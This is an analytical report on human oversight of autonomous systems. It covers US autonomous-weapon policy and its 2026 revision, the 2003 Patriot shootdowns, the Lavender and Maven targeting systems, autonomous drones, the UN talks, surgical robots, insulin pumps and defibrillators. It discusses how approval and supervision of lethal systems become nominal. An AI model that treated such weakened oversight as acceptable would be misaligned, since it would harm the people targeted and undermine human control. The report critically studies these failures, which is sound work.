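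The interface must be easy for a trained operator to understand, for example by making clear which actions the operator performs and which the weapon performs. It must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions.

The division of actions lets operators know what will happen if they don't respond, which many civilian machines don't do. The interface duties cover the weapon's status but not what it will do next, why it classified an object as hostile or how likely it is to be wrong, all of which an overseer also needs to know. Another clause requires technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain, but those people could be engineers after an accident rather than an operator during an attack.

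The directive also requires weapons to complete engagements within a time frame, a geographic area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended. Within those limits, a weapon may attack without further operator input. If it can't stay within them, it must end the engagement or obtain further input before continuing, which moves the operator from on the loop to in the loop. If the operator doesn't reply, or can't because an enemy is jamming the radio, the weapon must stop.

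Limits on area and time protect people only to the extent that they are tight and the weapon can keep to them. A commander who sets an area of 50 square kilometres for six hours gives the weapon a wide choice of where and when to attack. The weapon must also be able to tell when it has left the area, which is hard if it relies on satellite navigation and somebody is interfering with the signal.

### Senior review and its exemptions

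Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. Four kinds of system are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, and select only "materiel" (equipment) as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, also against equipment only
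- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming.

Weapons exempt from the extra review must still meet the directive's requirements on testing, interfaces and human judgement. The exemption for defending unmanned vehicles was new in 2023, and the analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that it made a lethal version of the robot dog Spot easier to develop.

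The restriction to equipment still leaves people at risk, because aircraft count as equipment and most military aircraft had crews when the Pentagon first wrote the rule. A supervised weapon can therefore be exempt from senior review and still kill people if it misidentifies their aircraft as a missile.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls this a significant loophole, and quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. The Pentagon may have been building no weapons of the kind the review covers, or the exemptions may have covered everything it was building. The public can't tell which, because the Pentagon has said little about particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

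The directive never requires a human in the loop. It defines autonomous weapons by their ability to act without one and sets out how to get them approved. A Pentagon official nevertheless told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That might be true in the loose sense that a person always decides to use the weapon, but it is false if "in the loop" means that somebody approves each attack.

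### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive by 3 September in the White House memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). The memorandum also requires a yearly review to keep up with advances in AI. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. No revised text appears to have become public by early December, so it is unclear what the Pentagon has changed, if anything, and the 2023 wording remains the best guide to US policy.

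The memorandum indicates the direction the new directive may take. It requires agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and to ensure that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action "as needed". A supervisor with a stop button would meet this definition, but an analyst who reads the logs the next morning and changes a setting might also meet it. If the new directive replaced "appropriate levels of human judgment" with this definition of controllability, it would require even less than the old one.

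A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks that a rushed update would pose to American troops and their allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if it fielded weapons faster, shortened their testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Congress is working on its own rules, some of which a Senate panel has approved. It also reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic early in 2026, after the company refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

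The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, with a mission to build cheap unmanned systems at scale, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). If the plan succeeds, operators will have less attention for each drone, so a policy that depends on their judgement will be harder to follow.

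### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Gallego's worry about allies has a precedent. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot is a ground-based air defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky and its software classifies them. The system then either recommends that the crew fire or, in automatic mode, fires by itself unless the crew stops it.

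On 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission while a nearby Patriot crew watched for Iraqi missiles. According to the summary of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, a symbol on the crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent an electronic challenge that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired in self-defence and killed both men on board the Tornado.

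The software had applied its rules correctly, but the rules covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land matched them. The board thought the rules should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power without warning the aircrew. The battery also lacked the codes for a second kind of electronic check. Its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach their headquarters only through another battery's radio and had a poor picture of nearby air traffic.

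The operators had about a minute to decide, which is a long time in missile defence. The board found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had also focused on recognising general types of threat rather than spotting false alarms.

The crew were in the loop because they chose to launch. They could have refused, but they had no information suggesting that they should. The screen showed them the software's conclusion as a symbol. It would have helped them more to see how closely the track matched a missile's, and that the object was descending on a normal route towards a friendly airfield. The lack of a reply to the challenge looked like independent confirmation, but a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder would not have replied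 either.

The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot thought an enemy battery was about to fire and launched a missile that damaged the radar but hurt no one.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet. This time the system had tracked a ballistic missile that didn't exist, probably because of interference between radars, as Scharre explains in his 2018 book *Army of None*. An officer ordered a battery to bring its launchers to "ready" as a preparation, but they were in automatic mode and fired as soon as they were ready. With no ballistic missile to intercept, the two missiles hit the Hornet.

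Nobody on the ground had decided to attack at that moment. The people in charge thought "ready" meant the launchers would wait for a further order, but it actually removed the last obstacle to firing. The 2023 directive requires the interface to show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, which should prevent this confusion about what happens when no further order is given.

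The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a report summarised publicly in 2005. It praised the system's record against missiles but found that electronic identification of friendly aircraft worked very poorly and that batteries were not sharing a common picture of the sky. It also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack rather than the war in Iraq. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, through new software, displays and training.

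The imbalance between friendly aircraft and enemy missiles helps to explain this last finding. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software had wrongly flagged one sortie in a thousand as a missile, it would have produced 41 false alarms and nine real ones, so more than four in five alarms would have been false. A crew that trusted every alarm because the system identified friendly aircraft correctly 99.9% of the time would therefore have been wrong about most of its targets. That error rate is hypothetical, and the real one was evidently much lower, but the same arithmetic applies wherever friends greatly outnumber enemies.

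More human control would also have carried a risk. If the symbol had represented a real anti-radiation missile, a crew that waited to see whether it changed course could have died. The board of inquiry proposed tighter classification rules and better communications, which reduce false alarms without making the crew wait when a threat is real.

### Target lists

Software that recommends targets leaves the formal decision to a person, so its users are approvers. The best-known case is Lavender, an Israeli system that the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call described in April 2024 after interviewing six Israeli intelligence officers anonymously. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man. The officers also said the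 army knew from a sample that about 10% of the names were wrong.

At 20 seconds a name, one officer could approve the entire list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, 3,700 names would be wrong. Checking a target's sex would catch only the errors where the software had marked a woman. A man who had the same name or phone as a militant would stay on the list.

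The Israeli army rejected this account and denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definition in international law and in army rules, and that officers assess the expected civilian harm for each strike individually. The officers who gave the original account had instead described standing permissions, such as allowing 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant.

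Both accounts describe a person in the loop, but they differ on what that person did. Settling this would take evidence of how long approvers spent on each name, what they looked at and how often they refused, which a written procedure can't provide. The six officers gave a detailed account, but they were anonymous and outsiders cannot check it against the records.

The United States has a comparable system, Maven, which combines images and other data to find possible targets. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an operator using Maven could sign off on 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it, which cuts the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, so the faster process relied on less accurate identification. A US military technology official told Bloomberg that a person checks every step that involves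 AI.

Armies have a reasonable case for such software. It can search far more images than analysts could, which leaves analysts more time to examine the tanks it finds. But that benefit depends on whether commanders use the time saved to check each target more carefully or to approve more targets, and the figure of 80 an hour suggests they approve more.

A ship's crew must decide before an incoming missile arrives, but people approving a list of names usually have no such deadline, although a particular target may be about to move. If they have 20 seconds, the main reason is that somebody wants a certain number of strikes a day, and that person could give them more time by accepting fewer. Automation bias makes short reviews even riskier.

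Directive 3000.09 barely addresses this problem. A weapon can use software to identify possible targets, point them out to the operator and rank them, and still count as semi-autonomous, with no need for senior review, if an operator retains control over which to engage. The directive doesn't apply to systems that are not weapons, and a database that only produces names might not count as a weapon. *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. This change would at least make somebody examine the list and the approver together before they are in use.

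### Drones that finish an attack alone

Small attack drones in Ukraine need a radio link to their pilots, and both sides try to jam it. Ukrainian companies responded with terminal guidance, a form of autonomy in which the pilot selects a target on the screen and software flies the drone the rest of the way, even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the research centre CSIS, wrote in 2025 that this could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

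Such a drone is semi-autonomous under the US definition because the pilot chooses the target. But if the link is down after she locks on from 500 m, a drone flying at 25 m/s is beyond her control for the 20 seconds it takes to reach the target. In that time, a targeted soldier could surrender or a medic could reach him.

A small change in software could also move the drone into another category. Suppose smoke hides the truck the pilot selected, and the drone then finds a similar one. A drone programmed to break off attacks only what she chose, while one programmed to attack the second truck selects a target by itself. The two drones would have the same hardware, and video of an explosion would look the same for both.

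Outsiders struggle to establish whether an autonomous weapon has killed someone. United Nations experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but their report didn't show that a drone had chosen and killed anyone in that mode. In November 2026, activists said that armed drones able to strike independently had already been used in a few places in conflict zones, but not widely, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). To confirm a particular killing, an investigator would need the drone's record of whether a person had selected the target and when the link failed. That record is usually destroyed when the drone explodes, unless the drone transmitted it first.

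### Britain's policy and the Geneva talks

Like the Pentagon, Britain's Ministry of Defence doesn't promise a human in the loop. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), it said it would not develop fully autonomous weapons, and that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". That could be real-time supervision or limits that people set in advance. A House of Lords committee criticised the government in 2023 for having no working definition of an autonomous weapon, and the government declined to adopt one. Without a definition, the promise to avoid "fully" autonomous weapons is difficult to test, because even a ship's gun in automatic mode has a person who switched it on.

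Governments have discussed common rules for autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin by the end of 2026.

The treaty's review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, was the main opportunity to start negotiating a binding agreement, as seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed. Before the conference, 50 states including France, Germany and Italy had called for a strict mandate with a timetable, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which cites The Guardian. Britain, which had previously argued that existing international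 law is enough, did not sign the call. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

The United States preferred voluntary standards. Russia held that the laws of war already cover these weapons and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Militaries also worry about falling behind. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that some American defence leaders have said the United States may have to build lethal autonomous weapons if competitors do.

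*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank. By Thursday evening, delegates had put its main provisions in square brackets, which mark disputed text. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone. Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, and some of the account comes from corridor conversations, but JURIST and the Associated Press confirm the outcome.

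The convention's expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will decide whether to make it binding only after the draft is finished. The Swiss chair called this a significant step forward. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", and the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

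Many of the treaty's supporters have defensive guns on their own ships, so the two sides disagree less about these weapons than their slogans suggest. Since 2021 the Red Cross has proposed that states ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people can't adequately predict. States would limit the rest by type of target, duration, area and situation of use, and require human supervision with the ability to intervene in time. Directive 3000.09 also sets limits of time and area, and is more lenient towards weapons aimed at equipment. But it lets senior officials approve autonomous weapons that target people, which the Red Cross would ban, and the Pentagon can rewrite or waive it.

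Løvold concludes that states serious about legal rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did this, agreeing separate treaties in 1997 and 2008 without the convention's consensus rule. The United States and Russia joined neither. A treaty on autonomous weapons made in the same way could set a clear standard for human control, but at first it would probably not bind the countries building the most of these weapons.

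## Surgical robots and other medical machines

Surgical robots operate on patients who have usually agreed to the procedure, with a trained team in the room. Most of these robots make no decisions. A surgeon using the da Vinci, the best-known model, controls its every movement from a console. A few robots cut tissue by themselves once a surgeon has approved a plan. Insulin pumps and implanted defibrillators get much less live supervision, because nobody can approve a new insulin dose every five minutes, and a patient whose heart has stopped pumping can't authorise a shock.

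### Six levels of autonomy

Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed the best-known autonomy scale for medical robots in 2017. *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022) summarises it roughly as follows.

| Level | What the robot does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No autonomy | Copies the surgeon's movements | Controls everything |
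| 1. Robot assistance | Guides or restrains the surgeon's movements | Keeps continuous control |
| 2. Task autonomy | Performs one task, such as a row of stitches | Starts the task |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Produces plans and carries out the accepted one | Selects or approves a plan |
| 4. High autonomy | Makes medical decisions | Supervises, as a qualified doctor |
| 5. Full autonomy | Performs a whole operation | Nothing |

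At level 3, the surgeon is in the loop for the plan and on the loop for the cutting or sewing.

*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) appears to be the latest full count of approved products. It identified 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023. Of these, 42 were at level 1, four at level 2 and three at level 3, with none higher. The level 3 robots mill bone for joint replacements, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair for transplants. Only 19 of the 49 had accompanying data from clinical tests, including all three at level 3.

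The FDA prefers the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" to emphasise that a surgeon directly and continuously controls the instruments. That description doesn't fit a robot that mills bone while the surgeon watches. More such robots are arriving, including a semi-autonomous knee-replacement robot made by Monogram, which the FDA cleared in March 2025, according to Monogram's new owner, Zimmer Biomet (2025).

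Papers apply the levels differently. Lee and colleagues put bone milling at level 3, but *Surgery 4.0* puts it at level 4, together with laser eye surgery and some radiation treatment. One reason may be that Tamás Haidegger's 2019 revision of the scale moved the boundary between the two levels. In Yang's version, a robot that carries out a plan approved by a person is at level 3, whereas in Haidegger's it reaches level 4 if it carries out the complete procedure. A hospital comparing two products therefore needs to know which version each manufacturer used. A technical standard described in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* is more informative, because it separately assesses how far the machine generates, selects, executes and monitors each option.

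### A robot that proposes its stitches

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) sews two cut ends of bowel together through small openings in the abdomen. This is harder than milling bone because bowel stretches and moves with every breath. Surgeons first cut the bowel, hang the ends in position and attach markers that the robot's camera can track.

STAR waits for a pause in the patient's breathing, builds a three-dimensional model of the tissue and produces two plans. One spaces the stitches evenly, and the other adds stitches at the corners, where leaks are more likely. The operator selects a plan and the robot begins to sew. After each stitch, it takes a new picture. If a marker on the tissue has moved more than 3 mm, the robot recommends a new plan, which the operator must also approve.

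Saeidi and colleagues tested STAR on artificial bowel and then on four live pigs. A surgeon operated on a fifth pig by hand for comparison.

| | STAR, artificial bowel | STAR, live pigs | Surgeon, live pig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Stitches | 118 | 86 | 21 |
| Stitches right first time | 83% | 66% | 57% |
| Average time | 55 minutes | 62 minutes | 26 minutes |

On artificial bowel, STAR needed 0.17 corrections per stitch, compared with 0.44 for surgeons using a da Vinci and 1.03 for surgeons using hand-held instruments. It also spaced its stitches more evenly. In the pigs, STAR still needed an operator, who had to adjust its position for 29 stitches, by as much as 8 mm.

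The results also give weaker support than Saeidi and colleagues suggest to their conclusion that STAR could match expert surgeons at making leak-free joins. When they tested the healed bowel a week later, the surgeon's join and two of STAR's held at 1.2 psi, the highest pressure they used. STAR's other two leaked at 0.23 and 0.12 psi. With only one pig for comparison, the experiment can't establish whether the robot did worse than the surgeon, but it doesn't show that the robot did as well.

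Planning and supervision took almost 19 of the 62 minutes STAR needed in the pigs. The remaining time, about 43 minutes, was partly due to the researchers limiting the robot's speed for safety. They had also added a step in which the operator approved each firing of the needle.

The operator saw a 2D camera image, the proposed plans, and warnings about moving tissue and possible collisions. Saeidi and colleagues considered a 2D image sufficient for supervision because the robot took its own 3D measurements. But STAR couldn't measure the force at the tip of its tool or detect whether both layers of bowel were between its jaws, so the operator had to check the layers by eye. The researchers planned to add a sensor for this. Until a robot has one, its approval screen should at least show a close view of the jaws and state that no sensor has confirmed that both layers are between them.

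A person can reasonably approve the needle's position but not choose when to fire it, because the tissue stays still for about 1.1 seconds at the end of each breath and the needle takes half a second to pass through it. Once someone has approved the position, a robot can reliably fire the needle within that pause.

### A robot that takes spoken corrections

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that learned part of a gallbladder removal from recordings of people doing it. The robot places three clips on the duct that drains the gallbladder and three on the artery that feeds it, then cuts each between the clips. This part of the operation has 17 tasks, including the first grasp and the movements back to reload or change tools.

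SRT-H completed all 17 steps on eight gallbladders from dead pigs without human intervention. It corrected itself about six times per procedure, according to ZME Science. Axel Krieger, who led the work, told Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that a surgeon could always stop the robot and take over, and that the team ran it slowly to give the surgeon time to do so.

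The robot's planner uses camera images to generate an instruction in ordinary English, and its controller turns the instruction into movement. If something goes wrong, the planner replaces the task instruction with a correction, such as moving the right gripper away. A person can therefore instruct the robot in the same kind of language, as in DOTmed's example, "move the left arm a bit to the left".

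This design could make it unusually easy to see what a robot is about to do, because the surgeon's screen can show the planner's sentence directly. This would help most when the robot corrects itself. In one video on the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once before the planner corrects it. A surgeon who sees only the instruments has to guess whether the robot has detected the error. If the screen shows "clip only the left tube", the surgeon can wait a moment to see whether the robot does so.

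The sentence does not give the planner's reason for changing its instruction or its confidence level. In *Autonomous task planning and situation awareness in robotic surgery* (2020), Ginesi, Meli and colleagues built a robot that plans from explicit logical rules, so it can explain its plans and failures to a supervisor. They tested it on moving rings between pegs, a training exercise that varies much less than an operation.

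Spoken commands can also fail. *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance* (2026) reports tests of a camera robot on a model of the body. The robot obeyed "stop" in all ten trials, but followed an instrument in only eight and levelled the picture in five. Ten trials are too few to justify relying on a spoken "stop" in a noisy operating room, and a foot pedal is faster.

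Eight successes out of eight are impressive for such a long sequence, but a robot that failed one operation in ten would still have a 43% chance of the same result. The test was also easier than surgery on a patient. Dead tissue doesn't bleed or move with breathing, and the red dye used to imitate blood didn't keep flowing. People had already separated the duct and artery from the surrounding tissue. Hansen, Kim and colleagues (*ImitateCholec*, 2026) excluded about 10% of the organs from the training recordings because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct. The robot therefore had no examples of anatomy with which a surgeon would especially want it to ask for help.

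### Live animals and patients

Krieger said in 2025 that live pigs were the next step. The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK, 2025) has since announced that its robot performed several kinds of surgical task in a living animal. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) went further in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* by letting a learned system cut with electric current. The system removed the appendix from three of four live rabbits.

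In each rabbit, the surgeon placed the instruments and handed over control. The robot then grasped and lifted the appendix, approached with the cutting tool and cut, in a single run of 15 to 34 seconds. The surgeon could take back control at any moment. The surgeon had to press a key to indicate which stage the robot had reached, because the software's estimate agreed with the surgeon's only 25% of the time. Without an accurate estimate of the stage, a robot can't reliably show a supervisor what it will do next.

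Current could flow only after several checks succeeded, including that the robot had requested it twice in a row, the cutting jaws were closed, and an operator's safety lock permitted it. The jaws were closed in every recorded sample of cutting. Software also monitored how far each instrument strayed from its entry point. The largest error under the robot's control was 0.84 mm, and the robot would have stopped at 5 mm.

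The handovers were less reassuring. Before each one, the surgeon checked whether six measurements of the instruments were within the range found in the training recordings. All six were for the first rabbit. Only four were for each of the second and third, but those operations went ahead. In the fourth operation, one arm started in an awkward position and a safety limit stopped it before the robot could act, so the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits were alive a week later. Four operations on one day can't show how often handovers would fail in a hospital.

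In people, robots have made more progress with bone. MedTech Dive reported that Monogram had completed what the company called the first fully autonomous saw-based knee replacement on a patient, in Ahmedabad, India, in July 2025. It was part of a trial of 102 operations with three months of follow-up. A patient cannot tell from the phrase "fully autonomous" whether a surgeon approved the plan or could stop the saw. No results from a human patient appear to have been published for STAR, SRT-H or the rabbit system.

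### Insulin pumps: the patient as supervisor

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, so they have to take it. Too little lets glucose build up in the blood, and too much can cause confusion, seizures or death. An automated insulin delivery system has a sensor under the skin that measures glucose about every five minutes, a program that calculates the dose and a pump that delivers it. The system can adjust the dose 288 times a day, mostly without the patient's involvement. Most systems still need the patient to enter the carbohydrates in a meal and confirm the dose, so the patient is in the loop for meals and on the loop for the rest of the day.

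The arrangement worked well in a six-month trial of 168 people that Brown and colleagues published in 2019. The automated system raised the share of time that glucose stayed in the target range from 61% to 71%, a gain of more than two hours a day. The share stayed at 59% for people who adjusted their own pumps.

A typical pump or its phone app displays the current glucose level, an arrow showing its direction, a graph of recent hours, the insulin still active in the body and whether automation is on. The active insulin matters because a dose keeps working for hours, and a patient who sees only a high reading may add a second dose that the first has made unnecessary. The display relies on the sensor, which can read falsely low if the patient sleeps on it.

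Alarms usually sound when glucose is low or falling fast, when it stays high, when the sensor loses contact or when insulin stops flowing. Stopping the pump is not a safe default, because a patient without insulin can become dangerously ill within hours. If sensor readings stop for about 20 minutes, many systems return to a preset background insulin rate or a restricted automatic mode.

Returning to manual mode can burden the patient at a bad time. The MiniMed 670G, which the FDA approved in 2016 as the first system of this kind, left automatic mode if glucose stayed above 250 milligrams per decilitre for three hours. That could be a sensible response to a blocked tube or a faulty sensor, but it could also wake somebody at night to deal with high glucose that the system had not corrected. Lal and colleagues followed 79 users and reported in 2019 that 46% had stopped using automatic mode within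 a year, mainly because of trouble with the sensor.

Frequent alarms can also lead people to respond slowly or not at all, which clinicians call alarm fatigue. Much of the evidence comes from hospitals. In 2014, Drew and colleagues reported 187 audible alarms per bed per day in the intensive care units they studied, and nearly nine in ten of the heart-rhythm alarms they checked were false. In 2015, Bonafide and colleagues found that nurses in a children's hospital responded more slowly when there had been more needless alarms in the previous two hours. The study was observational, so busy shifts may explain some of the delay.

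Patients at home may also sleep through alarms. In a 2005 study by Buckingham and colleagues, children and teenagers with an early glucose monitor woke to only 29% of individual alarms, although repeated alarms eventually woke them in 66% of episodes. Louder alarms would wake more of them but also their families, who might then turn the alarms off. Letting the insulin pump act first is often better. In a 2013 trial by Bergenstal and colleagues, pumps that paused insulin at a low reading reduced exposure to low glucose at night by more than a third. The pump can then sound an alarm only if glucose stays low despite the pause.

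### Implanted defibrillators: limits before, records after

In ventricular fibrillation, the heart quivers instead of pumping. The person usually loses consciousness within seconds, and the chance of survival falls by roughly 7–10% for each minute without a shock. An implanted defibrillator detects the rhythm, charges and delivers a shock, often within 10 to 20 seconds. Someone nearby with a suitable magnet could suspend the shocks, but would rarely be there in time or have any reason to intervene, so in practice people are out of the loop for each shock.

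Physicians supervise the device at other times. They choose its settings in advance, which Baum and Laux call the anticipatory mode, and review its records later, which they call the asynchronous mode. The settings include the heart rate at which the device acts, how long it waits in case the rhythm corrects itself, and whether it first tries a painless burst of pacing. The device stores an electrical trace of each episode, and a transmitter in the patient's home can send it to the clinic. A physician can use the trace to tell whether a shock saved the patient's life or treated a harmless fast rhythm.

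Well-chosen limits greatly improve a device's treatment decisions. Moss and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 1,500 patients to different device settings. Devices with conventional settings, which began treatment at 170 beats per minute, treated 20% of patients unnecessarily, compared with 4% when the device waited for 200 beats per minute. Fewer patients also died with the higher limit (16 compared with 34). Individual treatments were supervised no more closely in one group than in the other, so this is strong evidence that people can improve a machine's decisions without being present for them.

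Those limits need revising as the patient's condition changes. A shock that would once have given someone years of life may only cause pain when they are dying of cancer. Goldstein and colleagues interviewed relatives of 100 patients who had died with a defibrillator, and reported in 2004 that doctors had discussed switching it off in only 27 cases. The device's record couldn't have revealed this problem, because a patient may not want a shock even when it is technically correct.

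### What is different about medicine

Patients can consent to some risks of automation, but only if they know what those risks are. Before an operation, a patient needs to know which steps the robot will carry out, who can stop it, how it has performed on similar patients and what will happen if it fails. Under anaesthetic, the patient can't respond to anything unexpected, so the surgeon must judge what they would want. Someone with diabetes can stop using an insulin pump at any time, but a patient with an implanted defibrillator needs a clinician to switch it off.

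A **duty of care** requires clinicians to act competently in the patient's interest, and handing a task to a robot doesn't remove that duty. The surgeon must decide whether the robot suits the patient, watch it properly and be able to finish the operation without it. Lee and colleagues note that current robots control risk by making the surgeon the final decision-maker, but they doubt this will be enough at higher levels of autonomy. If nobody could have stopped a cut in time, the hospital and the manufacturer must bear more of the responsibility.

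The surgical team can spot problems independently of the robot. An anaesthetist may notice falling blood pressure before the robot detects bleeding, and an assistant at the table can see a robot arm pressing on the patient outside the camera's view. Team members can act on what they notice only if they know whether the robot or the surgeon is in control. STAR, for example, waits for an assistant to clear loose thread before it tightens a stitch, so the assistant has to know when the tool will move.

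Waiting for a person to approve a machine's action can harm the patient. Delays during surgery mean more time under anaesthetic, and an implanted defibrillator has to deliver its shock without waiting for approval. The safest form of oversight can also change during an operation. A surgeon has time to choose between two suture plans, but may have only seconds to respond when a vessel starts to bleed.

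### Bleeding during an autonomous step

Suppose a robot is removing a patient's gallbladder and has just cut the artery. One of the clips slips off, and the artery starts to bleed at 3 ml a second. After four seconds, blood hides the artery from the camera. The surgeon, supervising from a console, takes control after 15 seconds.

By then the patient has lost 45 ml, which an adult with about five litres of blood can easily tolerate. After five minutes, the loss would be 900 ml, which is seriously dangerous. The patient can therefore survive a short delay, but the surgeon loses their view before they can take over. The robot has to respond first, within limits the surgeon approved before the operation.

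The robot should sound an alarm, stop cutting, switch off any electric current and save the last clear picture. It shouldn't open its gripper or pull its tools out, because it may be holding something that limits the bleeding. Holding completely still isn't always safe, because the patient's breathing moves the tissue and a rigid gripper could tear it. The robot may need to follow that movement until the anaesthetist can briefly pause the breathing. It also shouldn't clip or burn tissue it can't see, because the duct that carries bile from the liver is close by.

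| What must be visible | Why the surgeon needs it |
|---|---|
| Who has control, and whether every arm has stopped | Two people, or a person and a robot, must not both try to move an instrument |
| The live picture next to the last clear one, with the likely source marked | The live picture may show only blood |
| The last completed step: three clips placed, artery cut, one clip missing | The surgeon can tell which vessel is probably bleeding and what remains to hold it |
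| What each instrument is gripping, and how hard, or "force unknown" | Releasing the wrong one could make the bleeding worse |
| Whether the electric current is off | The surgeon's first movement must not burn anything |
| How far each arm can still move, and whether the hand controls match it | The arm may be stuck near its limit, or jump when the surgeon takes over |
| Blood pressure, heart rate and estimated blood loss | These show how long the surgeon can spend looking for the source |

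The control system should hand over one arm at a time to the surgeon, who might leave the robot's gripper holding the gallbladder while using another arm to apply suction and press on the artery. The screen should confirm each transfer. Even after the view clears, the robot should need new approval to resume its plan, because the plan assumed that the clip was in place.

Sometimes the surgeon can't control bleeding with the robot and has to open the abdomen. Someone at the operating table must then release the instruments and move the arms away while the surgeon leaves the console and scrubs in. That person needs a display at the table showing which instrument is holding the bleeding vessel, so they can remove it last.

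## How to record and test human oversight

Accident investigators were usually neither approving the robot's actions nor supervising them, so they depend on the stored record. Without it, they have only people's memories, even if the robot's live display was excellent. The record is a third kind of observability, alongside the approver's request and the supervisor's display. Archibald and colleagues similarly separate logs that show a teammate what a drone is doing now from logs for later forensic analysis.

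### What a record must hold

Suppose the rescue leader approves lifting slab 14, and rubble falls on the survivor. Months later, an investigator has to decide whether she judged badly, the robot showed her misleading information, or nobody could have done better.

| What the record holds | Entry for slab 14 | What the investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor inputs | Picture from the drill hole, sound of tapping, water level | Whether there was any sign of the danger |
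| Options considered | Lift, wait for a crew, do nothing, with the estimated harm of each | Whether the robot missed a better option |
| Rules applied | Consent rule, ban on dragging, software version | Whether the rules fitted and the robot followed them |
| What the screen showed | The 14:25 request as it appeared on her tablet, where the picture failed to load | Whether she could have known what the robot knew |
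| What the person did, and when | Opened the request at 14:29, pressed "approve" at 14:31 | How long she had it open and what she checked |
| The default action | With no answer, the arm stays off the slab | Whether the lift depended on her approval |
| What the robot did next | Raised the north edge 15 cm at 14:32 | Whether it stayed within the approval |

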